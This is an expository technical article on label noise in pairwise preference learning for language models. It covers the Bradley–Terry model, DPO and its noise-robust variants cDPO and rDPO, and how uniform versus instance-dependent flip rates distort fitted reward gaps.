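# Instance-dependent noise models for learning from pairwise preferences

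## What does it mean for label noise to depend on the comparison?

Developers train language models partly on judgments about which of two responses to a prompt is better. A person or another model labels one response the winner, and training then makes responses like it more probable. Some of these labels are wrong. In the simplest noise model, every label has the same chance of being wrong, whatever the prompt and responses. Instance-dependent noise models instead let the chance of error, or the amount of randomness in the choice, vary from one pair of responses to the next. Researchers studied both kinds of noise in ordinary classification, where a label names the content of a picture or the topic of a text, before they studied them in preferences.

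### From a comparison to a trained model

A comparison (or pair) consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking which response won. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recruited 300 crowd workers and gave each of them ten pairs from a public dataset of helpfulness comparisons. Workers read the prompt and both responses, shown in random left–right order, then picked the more helpful response and ticked a reason. Three workers judged each pair. Their choices matched the dataset's existing label 59% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The dataset's makers had reported only 63% agreement with their own annotators.

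To learn from such labels, a developer needs a model of how people choose. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the latent reward, a number that stands for how good a response is and that nobody observes. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, makes the probability of preferring $y_1$ a function of the reward gap alone:

$$p=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

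Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $p$ is the clean preference probability, meaning the probability before any noise corrupts the label. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

A reward model is a neural network, usually a language model that outputs a single number, that estimates $r$. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood, choosing parameters that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For one comparison with labelled winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the loss to minimise is $-\log\sigma$ of the estimated reward gap, winner minus loser. The loss is about 0.05 if the network puts the winner 3 units ahead and about 3.05, some sixty times as much, if it puts the winner 3 units behind. A wrong label on an easy pair therefore strongly affects the fit, and the loss provides no way to tell it from a correct label that the network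 has yet to learn.

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second stage trains the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their derivation starts from the known solution of the second stage. The best language model $\pi$ for a reward $r$ takes the reference model's probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, multiplies each by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to one. The number $\beta>0$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Solving for the reward gives

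$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ involves a sum over every possible response, which is hopelessly expensive to compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can supply. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) for one comparison is

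$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\,\big(u(y_w)-u(y_l)\big),\qquad u(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The log-probability ratio $u(y)$ is positive when the model in training gives a response more probability than the reference model does, and $\beta\,u(y)$ serves as that response's reward. The quantity $m$ is the implicit margin: the reward gap that DPO computes from the two models, signed towards the labelled winner. A negative $m$ means that the model in training ranks the pair the other way round from the label.

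DPO inherits the reward model's sensitivity to wrong labels. Each comparison's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-m)$, which is close to 1 when the model strongly disagrees with the label and close to 0 when it strongly agrees. This is sensible when the label is correct, because training then focuses on the comparisons the model still gets wrong. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ROPO* that when the label is wrong, the same weighting gives the bad comparison the greatest influence.

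### Ordering errors and flips

The literature uses "noise" for both ordering errors and flips, which causes much confusion. An ordering error is a label that favours the response with the lower latent reward. A flip is a reversal that happens after the labeller has drawn the label from the clean preference model, as when a worker clicks the wrong button or a vandal edits the file. If a pair has a reward gap of 0.4, so that $p$ is about 0.6, an attentive labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly will still choose the lower-reward response about 40% of the time, producing ordering errors without any flips.

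The 40 ordering errors are necessary for maximum likelihood estimation, because the fit derives the gap of 0.4 from their share of the data. If a curator removed them all, one response would always win in the remaining data, and the estimated gap would grow without limit. Flips, by contrast, distort the proportions, so a fit that ignores them gets the gap wrong. A flip can also correct an ordering error by turning an unlucky draw back into the right order, so neither category contains the other.

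Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, model labelling in two stages. People first label according to their real intentions, and then something external, such as distraction or malicious alteration, corrupts the result. Other papers separate these stages less clearly. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe noisy pairs as "incorrect and ambiguous" but analyse only random flips, although an ambiguous pair can produce a split vote without any flip. Liang and colleagues also work with flips, but a footnote gives every clean label a probability above one half. This rules out clean labels that favour the lower-scoring response, which the Bradley–Terry model they start from allows.

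Ordering errors and flips are the same if an uncorrupted teacher always picks the option with the higher reward. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use such a teacher in their main experiments, which compare short recordings of simulated robots whose true rewards are known. They also define an uncorrupted teacher who chooses at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, for whom the two can differ. Human labellers are unlikely to be as consistent as the first teacher. *PLC-DPO* (2026) allows for this by treating each recorded label as clean, flipped or a tie, so a near tie need not count as a flip.

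### The flip equation

Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of a flip and $q$ the observed preference probability, the probability that the recorded label names the first response. There are two ways for that to happen. The clean label names the first response and survives, or it names the second and a flip reverses it. Adding the two gives

$$q=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)$$

This is equivalent to $q-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)(p-\tfrac12)$, so flips pull the observed probability $q$ towards one half. With $p=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, for example, $q$ is 0.74. At $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$ the label carries no information, and above one half it is wrong more often than not.

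Under uniform noise, $\varepsilon$ is one number for the whole dataset. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume this rate is below one half and known in advance, though in practice they tune it by cross-validation. Other losses that use a single flip rate also assume uniform noise. Instance-dependent noise replaces the number with a function, $\varepsilon(x,y_1,y_2)$. The equation for any one pair is unchanged, but the flip rate can now vary between pairs. Suppose two comparisons both have $p=0.9$, and the flip probability is 0.05 in one and 0.4 in the other. Their observed probabilities are 0.86 and 0.58. A uniform model with the average rate, 0.225, gives 0.72 for both, which is too low for the first and too high for the second.

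Li and colleagues write the same equation with a general noise function and recover uniform noise by setting that function to a constant. They also require the function to be symmetric, so swapping the two responses doesn't change the flip probability. Xu and colleagues build the same property into the features they use to predict flips, because the order of two responses in a file is arbitrary.

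### Why the chance of error might vary

When two answers are nearly equal, such as two correct sets of instructions for boiling an egg that differ by a sentence, the labeller has little to go on and may well choose differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called a response "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance, and a changed answer does not show which of the two choices was the mistake. *ReFigBench* (2026), a larger dataset in which annotators compared reconstructions of scientific figures, shows a similar pattern. An automated judge agreed with people's decisive choices 46.7% of the time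 when its own scores for the two entries were less than two points apart, and 87.0% of the time when they were more than ten apart. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) also found that human annotators agreed less when the systems they were comparing were close in quality.

Near ties are the best-documented case, but they are also where a varying flip probability is least necessary. The Bradley–Terry model already makes choices between close responses more random. And in a perfect tie, where $p=\tfrac12$, the flip equation gives $q=\tfrac12$ for every value of $\varepsilon$, so flips do not change the label frequencies.

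If two answers are each a thousand words long and one has a serious mistake in its last paragraph, the reward gap may be large, yet a tired reader could miss the mistake. Xu and colleagues use response length as a predictor of flips, reasoning that long texts put more load on the annotator. De Langis and colleagues have direct evidence that annotators skip words, especially near the ends of responses. Their interface blurred the text except under the mouse pointer, which let them record what people read. But annotators who disagreed with each other had read about the same share of the words (57%) as annotators who agreed (58%). The data therefore don't establish that skipping leads to wrong labels, and they exclude the longest tenth of the texts.

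The third case is a fluent wrong answer paired with a clumsy right one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar among clinicians, who compared medical answers and also rated each one. In 5,168 comparisons, a statistical model using only length, clarity and completeness explained the clinicians' choices slightly better than one using only accuracy and harmlessness. However, clinicians rated their chosen answer as less accurate than the rejected one in just 2.1% of pairs. That figure probably misses some of the relevant errors, because the same clinician supplied both the choice and the ratings, and someone who chose a false answer for its fluency could also have rated it as accurate.

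The flip equation does not quite fit this example. Fluency biases mistakes towards the more fluent answer, whereas the equation gives a label the same probability of being flipped whichever response it favors. This mismatch is harmless when $p$ is near 0 or 1, because almost all clean labels then favor the same response, but it matters more when clean labels are split between the two responses.

### How common is disagreement?

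Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual annotations behind two human-labelled datasets and counted the pairs on which annotators favoured different responses, leaving aside cases where every preference was slight or a tie. They found such divergence in 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 and about 39% of those in MultiPref. These figures measure disagreement, not error, because two people can want different things without either being wrong. In samples of the diverging pairs, differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Mistakes in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

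Error is much harder to count, since somebody has to know the right label. Liang and colleagues cite a range of 20% to 40% from earlier studies. This range recurs in the literature, but they describe it as covering incorrect or ambiguous preferences, so it doesn't separate error from ambiguity. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used a program to flag suspicious labels in five datasets, and the share flagged ranged from 1.44% to 47.77%. The flagged labels aren't confirmed errors, and such a wide range is a reason not to rely on any single number.

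### Where a method can put the dependence

A method that treats comparisons unequally must do so somewhere in its loss, and four places are common. In the table, $m$ is the implicit margin in DPO, or the estimated reward gap between the labelled winner and loser in a reward model.

| What varies between pairs | Loss for one pair | Typical setting for a doubtful pair |
|---|---|---|
| Flip probability $\varepsilon$ | $-\log\big((1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)\big)$ | $\varepsilon$ near one half, or higher if the label is probably reversed |
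| Noise scale $s$ | $-\log\sigma(m/s)$ | large $s$ |
| Target margin $\gamma$ | $-\log\sigma(m-\gamma)$ | small $\gamma$ |
| Weight $w$ | $-w\log\sigma(m)$ | small $w$ |

Xu and colleagues estimate a flip probability for each pair, which is the chance that its label is reversed. A noise scale divides the reward gap before it enters the logistic function, so a large scale makes even a wide gap compatible with nearly random choices. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) applies this idea with a reward model that learns both a mean reward and a standard deviation for each response. A target margin sets how far the winner's reward should exceed the loser's, and a method can make it high for clear wins and low for narrow ones. A weight changes how much a comparison counts in training without changing the shape of the loss. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference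 Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a function that assigns these weights. Distributionally robust losses also work through weights, by training against an unfavourable reweighting of the data.

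## How much uneven error does the Bradley–Terry model already allow for?

The plain Bradley–Terry loss has none of these four adjustments, but it already implies more ordering errors on close pairs than on others. A method that adds its own noise term can therefore correct for errors that the loss already accounts for.

### Deriving the model from random impressions

Imagine a labeller who forms an impression of each response and picks the one that made the better impression. Each impression is the latent reward plus a random error:

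$$U_1=r_1+\eta_1,\qquad U_2=r_2+\eta_2$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are short for $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$. The errors can stand for passing moods or lapses of attention. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, attach them to the annotators instead. In their version each annotator would give the same answer every time but has personal biases about the two responses, and the label looks random because it depends on who happened to receive the pair.

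Now let the errors be independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. If the first impression takes the value $u$, the second falls below it with probability $\exp(-e^{r_2-u})$. Multiplying this by the density of $U_1$ at $u$ and adding up over all values of $u$ gives

$$P(U_1>U_2)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{r_1-u}\exp(-e^{r_1-u})\,\exp(-e^{r_2-u})\,du$$

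and the substitution $t=e^{-u}$ makes the integral easy:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{r_1}\exp\!\big(-(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})\,t\big)\,dt=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proves a slightly more general version, which assumes only that the difference between the two impressions follows a logistic distribution with scale 1, centred on the reward gap. Independent Gumbel errors are one way to get such a difference.

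Nothing about people gives a particular reason to choose the Gumbel distribution for the errors. Assuming normal errors instead gives Thurstone's 1927 model, which has a similar S-shaped curve but a less convenient formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends reading the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

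### The ordering-error curve

Write $\Delta$ for the reward gap. The labeller picks the lower-reward response with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|\Delta|}}$$

which is about 38% for a gap of 0.5, 27% for a gap of 1, 12% for a gap of 2 and 2% for a gap of 4. The standard likelihood is therefore already an instance-dependent noise model, in which the error rate depends on the gap and on nothing else.

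The overall share of ordering errors in a dataset depends on how widely the gaps vary. For normally distributed rewards, Sun and colleagues calculate that 32.5% of labels are ordering errors when the gaps have a variance of 1, 27.5% when it is 2, 22.2% when it is 4 and 15.7% when it is 10. The paper lists these figures against the variance of a single response's reward, but its formula yields them only if the number is the variance of the gap. So a dataset full of close pairs could reach the lower half of the 20% to 40% range that Liang and colleagues cite without any flips. A high error rate is therefore not enough to show that flips are common in real data, though they may be.

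### How the fit treats a surprising label

The reward-model loss has the same gradient weight, $\sigma(-m)$, that Rafailov and colleagues derive for DPO. This weight gives wrong labels a lot of influence, but it is exactly right if errors follow the Bradley–Terry curve. Suppose a pair with a true gap of 4 has 1,000 labels, and the estimated gap has reached 4. About 982 labels name the better response, and each pushes the estimate up with a weight of 0.018. The other 18 name the worse response, and each pushes it down with a weight of 0.982. Both totals are about 17.7, so the estimate stays at 4.

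If labelers choose the first response with probability $p$ and the current estimate of the gap is $\hat\Delta$, the average push on the estimate is $p-\sigma(\hat\Delta)$, which is zero only when the estimate gives the true preference probability. Surprising labels are rare, so each one has to push hard to keep the estimated gap from growing too large. This strong push becomes a problem when surprising labels are more common than the logistic curve predicts.

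### Counting near-tie errors twice

Suppose a hundred people label a pair whose true gap is 0.5, and 38 of them choose the lower-reward response. A plain Bradley–Terry fit needs those 38 labels to recover the gap. A developer who also treats them as flips and sets $\varepsilon=0.38$ counts them twice. The flip equation then gives $p-\tfrac12=0.12/0.24=\tfrac12$, so $p=1$ and the estimated gap is infinite. Setting $\varepsilon=0.2$ instead raises the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.87.

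The Bradley–Terry model already predicts disagreement on close pairs, which is easy to mistake for extra noise. A flip probability should cover only errors beyond those the model predicts, and near a tie that excess may be small or zero.

Throwing out close pairs also has a drawback, because these pairs have the most ordering errors but are among the most useful for measuring reward gaps. Sun and colleagues bound the error in an estimated reward gap, with a term of the form $p(1-p)$ in the denominator. The bound becomes very loose when one response almost always wins, so they advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

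### A dataset with a third of its labels changed

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) came close to directly testing whether such errors need correcting. Their experiment measured how the benefit of a reward model grows with the number of comparisons used to train it. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of a human labeller, so they knew the "true" reward of every response. For each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, they sampled 600 responses from a smaller language model and split them into 300 pairs, which gave 300,000 comparisons in total.

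They labelled these comparisons in two ways. In the noiseless version, the response with the higher true reward always won. In the noisy version, they drew each label once from the Bradley–Terry model, using the true reward gap, and kept it fixed. The two versions disagreed on 33.6% of the labels, entirely because of Bradley–Terry randomness, since they added no other flips. If the gaps were normally distributed, that share would imply a standard deviation a little below 1, so most pairs would be close in true reward.

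Aouad and colleagues then trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using the ordinary pairwise logistic loss and one pass through the data. They used each model to pick the best of up to 8,192 candidate responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average true reward it achieved. Their theory predicts that this peak grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. With noiseless labels, a curve of that form explained 99.2% of the variance for the 0.6-billion-parameter reward model and 98.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. With noisy labels, it explained 95.1% and 96.3%, respectively. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted far worse with both kinds of labels. For the smaller model with noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ (95.4%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

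So the trend survived even though a third of the labels had changed and the loss did not correct for it. No pair had a second label, so errors could average out only across different pairs. However, a good fit shows only that the curve kept its shape, not how much the noise lowered the reward at a given dataset size. Aouad and colleagues suspect that more comparisons are needed to see the predicted trend clearly when labels are noisy. They also tested noisy labels only on their two smaller reward models, not the 4-billion-parameter one. And the noise had exactly the form that the loss assumes, which nobody can guarantee for human labels.

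### Errors that do not follow the curve

The Bradley–Terry model predicts almost no errors at large gaps, but people still make some. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human comparisons of one- to two-second clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, reasoning that people have a constant probability of error that doesn't fall to zero however large the gap. Half of the random answers are right by chance, so this is equivalent to a uniform flip rate of 5%. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the 2017 paper doesn't explain the choice of 10%, and tests a version that learns the figure from data.

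The table shows the effect of such random answers. The last column gives the gap that a plain Bradley–Terry model would estimate from many labels for that one pair.

| True gap | Ordering errors, Bradley–Terry alone | Ordering errors with 10% random answers | Gap that a plain fit estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 39.0% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.2% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 15.7% | 1.68 |
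| 4 | 1.8% | 6.6% | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 2.94 |

The random answers hardly matter near a tie, but at a gap of 4 they more than triple the error rate. The estimated gap never exceeds 2.94, however large the true gap is. The case for a separate flip term is therefore strongest on easy pairs, although annotator disagreement draws attention to the hard ones. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons of simulated robot behaviour, gives its artificial labellers separate settings for Bradley–Terry randomness and flips.

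The effect of the shrinkage depends on how the developer uses the rewards. In the table, a larger gap always has a larger estimate, and Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to pick the best response only needs to rank responses correctly. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty is more sensitive to shrinkage because the size of the reward determines how far the language model moves from its reference.

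The model also cannot represent errors that depend on something other than the gap. Suppose two pairs both have a gap of 2, but one consists of short answers and the other of very long ones, and tired readers get the long pair wrong 30% of the time. The Bradley–Terry error rate is 12% for both. A fit can match the long pair's error rate only by reducing its gap to 0.85, which makes a difficult comparison look like a close one. A consistent taste for long or polished answers causes a different problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that the fitted reward represents whatever aspects of a response the labeller is using. If labellers favour length, length becomes part of the reward, and the fit doesn't mark it as an error.

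Finally, the standard model uses a single noise scale for all comparisons. This would be harmless if every comparison were equally hard, since a common scale only changes the units of the reward. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objects that some questions are intrinsically harder to judge than others, and likens using a single scale to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. Sun proposes learning the variability of the judgments alongside the rewards, and later methods with variable noise scales develop this idea.

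### Why one pair never contradicts the model

All these limits disappear if there is only one pair to explain. Any observed preference probability $q$ strictly between 0 and 1 equals a Bradley–Terry probability with the gap

$$\Delta=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

In the earlier example, $p=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$ gave $q=0.74$. A pair with a gap of 1.05 and no flips gives the same $q$, so we could not distinguish the two cases even with a million labels.

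The model starts to restrict the possible win rates when pairs share responses. Suppose A, B and C answer the same prompt and have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Under the model, A should beat B 73% of the time, B should beat C 73% of the time, and A should beat C 88% of the time. Now suppose A and C are unusually hard to compare with each other, with a noise scale of 4, so that A beats C only 62% of the time. No set of rewards can produce 73%, 73% and 62%, because the first two percentages imply a gap of 2 between A and C. Ten responses form 45 pairs but have only nine independent reward gaps, so there are many ways for the win rates to contradict the model.

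Preference datasets rarely offer such chances. Sun and colleagues contrast them with a public arena in which 130 language models had met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model. In a typical training set, each response appears in only one comparison. The Bradley–Terry model then restricts the preference probabilities only through the reward network, which scores every response with the same parameters, so fitting one pair constrains the scores of others. The strength of that constraint depends on how flexible the network is.

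Without stronger assumptions, some differences in noise stay hidden even when pairs share responses. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) starts from the same Gumbel derivation but gives each prompt its own noise scale. If the scale and all the rewards for one prompt double, every choice probability stays the same. A plain Bradley–Terry fit can therefore reproduce the labels on a noisy prompt well, but its estimated reward gaps there will be smaller.

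### One hard label per pair

Expected and surprising labels can balance only if both are present. When a pair has just one label, nothing in that pair's own data limits the margin $m$. The loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.47 at a margin of 0.5 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. This happens even if the true gap is 0.5 and the label had a 38% chance of naming the worse response.

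*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves that every optimum of the DPO loss has an infinite margin on every training pair if no response appears in more than one pair and the model can adjust each response's probability separately. This holds for any positive $\beta$, so a stronger penalty can slow the growth of the margins but can't keep them finite at the optimum. Nearly all the probability can even go to responses that were never in the data, rather than to the winners. Real language models share parameters between responses, and developers stop training early, so margins stay finite. Fisch and colleagues nevertheless consider this extreme case fairly realistic, since many datasets have one label per pair and the models have billions of parameters.

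Separate reward models offer some protection. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) relays an argument by Azar and colleagues that DPO loses an important source of regularisation when it drops the learnt reward function. Fisch and colleagues restore a reward model and train the language model so that its implicit margin matches the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses, which gives every pair a finite target. This method performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and better on biased data.

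DPO can thus overshoot badly on a near tie even when no labels in the dataset are flipped. A method that reduces the influence of close pairs may improve the result just by limiting this overshoot, so a better win rate would not show that those labels were flipped.

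## What goes wrong when one flip rate is used for every comparison?

The two best-known corrections for flipped labels, cDPO and rDPO, assume uniform noise. Each combines the ordinary DPO loss with the loss for the opposite label. cDPO adds the second loss and rDPO subtracts it, so they change the fitted reward gaps in opposite directions.

### cDPO and rDPO

Write $\ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss on one comparison. Reversing the label changes the sign of the implicit margin, so the opposite label would give $\ell(-m)$. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues credit to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, averages the two losses:

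$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

This is label smoothing, an older technique from classification that treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right. Robust DPO (rDPO), which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a minus sign and a rescaling:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

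The minus sign makes the effect of flips cancel on average. A clean label with margin $m$ stays the same with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise flips, which changes the margin to $-m$. Averaging the two rDPO losses with these probabilities cancels the $\ell(-m)$ terms and leaves $\ell(m)$ with the coefficient $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2=1-2\varepsilon$. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives exactly the DPO loss on the clean label, so Ray Chowdhury and colleagues call the rDPO loss unbiased.

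Because $\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+m$, both formulas reduce to the DPO loss plus a term proportional to the margin. For large margins, this term raises the loss in cDPO and lowers it in rDPO.

| Method | Loss for one comparison | Gradient weight | Fitted preference probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\ell(m)$ | $\sigma(-m)$ | $q$ |
| cDPO | $\ell(m)+\varepsilon m$ | $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$ | $(1-\varepsilon)q+\varepsilon(1-q)$ |
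| rDPO | $\ell(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}m$ | $\sigma(-m)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ | $\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ |

The last column shows where each loss has its minimum when one pair has a great many labels. With $p=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, so that $q=0.74$, rDPO recovers the true 0.90, while DPO gives 0.74 and cDPO gives 0.64. The cDPO formula is the flip equation with $q$ in place of $p$, so in effect cDPO applies the flips a second time and ends up further from $p$ than uncorrected DPO.

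When each pair has only one label, the DPO loss keeps pushing the margin up, though ever more weakly, and the margin overshoots. cDPO is biased but limits this overshoot, because its weight reaches zero at $m=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 1.39 at $\varepsilon=0.2$, and becomes negative at larger margins. rDPO is unbiased but makes the overshoot worse. Its weight never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is one third at the same rate, so the upward push never fades away and the loss has no lower bound.

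Even when the flip rate is known and uniform, rDPO needs more data than DPO does on clean labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on rDPO's estimation error that grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. By that bound, rDPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO on clean labels to match its accuracy, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4.

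Some papers print the cDPO formula under the name rDPO. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this and then analyses rDPO as label smoothing. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the right formula in a proof, but its list of baselines gives rDPO a plus sign, which makes it cDPO times a constant. The same list swaps the two weights in cDPO. That must be a misprint, because with no flips the printed loss would train on reversed labels, and the paper's cDPO model did about as well as DPO in that setting. A published "rDPO" result may therefore come from either loss, and the only way to tell which is to check the code.

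### The average rate applied to two groups

Labels in a large dataset are unlikely to be equally reliable. *RE-PO*, a paper on robust training, lists varying expertise, inconsistent instructions and low-effort feedback among the causes of label noise. Suppose that $p=0.8$ for every pair, and that careful annotators labelled half of the comparisons with a flip rate of 0.05, while careless ones labelled the other half with a flip rate of 0.35. The observed preference probabilities are 0.77 in the reliable group and 0.59 in the unreliable one. A developer who knows only the average flip rate sets $\varepsilon=0.20$. The table shows the fitted probabilities, with reward gaps in brackets.

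| Group | Truth | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable ($\varepsilon=0.05$) | 0.80 (1.39) | 0.77 (1.21) | 0.66 (0.67) | 0.95 (2.94) |
| Unreliable ($\varepsilon=0.35$) | 0.80 (1.39) | 0.59 (0.36) | 0.55 (0.22) | 0.65 (0.62) |

rDPO overshoots on the reliable group and undershoots on the unreliable one. The true gaps are equal, but rDPO makes one 4.8 times as large as the other, whereas DPO with no correction makes it 3.3 times as large. The average of the two rDPO probabilities is exactly 0.80, so a check of average calibration against clean labels would find nothing wrong.

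The average rate is right for a model that cannot distinguish the groups. Such a model fits a single gap to the pooled labels, where $q=0.68$, and rDPO correctly returns 0.80. But a language model takes the text as input and can often distinguish the groups, for example when the unreliable labels belong to the long answers.

The correction can also fail completely. Raise $p$ to 0.95 in the reliable group, so that $q=0.905$. With $\varepsilon=0.20$, the rDPO formula gives

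$$\frac{0.905-0.20}{0.60}=1.175$$

which is not a probability. No finite margin balances the pushes, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, even with unlimited labels for the pair. This happens whenever $q$ exceeds $1-\varepsilon$, because the labels then agree more often than the assumed flip rate allows. In the reliable group, any pair with $p$ above five sixths, or a reward gap above 1.61, is enough.

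A developer can avoid the problem by assuming a rate no higher than the most reliable group's. Setting $\varepsilon=0.05$ gives the right answer in that group but only 0.60 in the unreliable group, so most of the noise stays uncorrected. Xu and colleagues instead estimate a flip probability for each pair.

### What the labels still get right

Uneven flips do not change which response most labels favour, provided that every flip probability is below one half. Flips multiply the distance of $p$ from one half by $1-2\varepsilon$, which is then positive, so $q$ and $p$ lie on the same side. cDPO and rDPO, with any assumed rate below one half, multiply the distance of $q$ from one half by another positive number, so these methods all pick the right winner if a pair has enough labels. However, $q$ is 0.27 away from one half in the reliable group and only 0.09 in the unreliable group, so a pair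 in the unreliable group needs about nine times as many labels to identify the winner with the same confidence.

Using one flip rate for every comparison loses the size of the preference, which training uses. The optimal policy for a given reward multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by $\exp(\Delta/\beta)$, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. In the two-group example with $\beta=1$, this factor should be 4 for both groups, but the rDPO fit gives 19 for the reliable group and 1.9 for the unreliable one. As a result, the model changes far too much on prompts with careful annotators and too little on the others. A smaller $\beta$ makes the disparity worse. At $\beta=0.5$, the factor should be 16, but rDPO gives 361 and 3.4.

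The reward order can also be wrong when one reward function has to fit many pairs. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 4, 3 and 0, and clean labels follow a Bradley–Terry model. A is very long, so readers flip 40% of the labels in any comparison that includes it, but they never flip a label between B and C. The labels then favour A over B 55% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 95% of the time. The majority label is correct for every pair. But if each pair has equally many labels, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their total win rate, so it puts B (1.41) above A (1.14). cDPO doesn't change this ranking, because it pulls all three win rates towards one half by the same factor. Even when each response appears in only one pair, the shared parameters of a reward network can force similar compromises.

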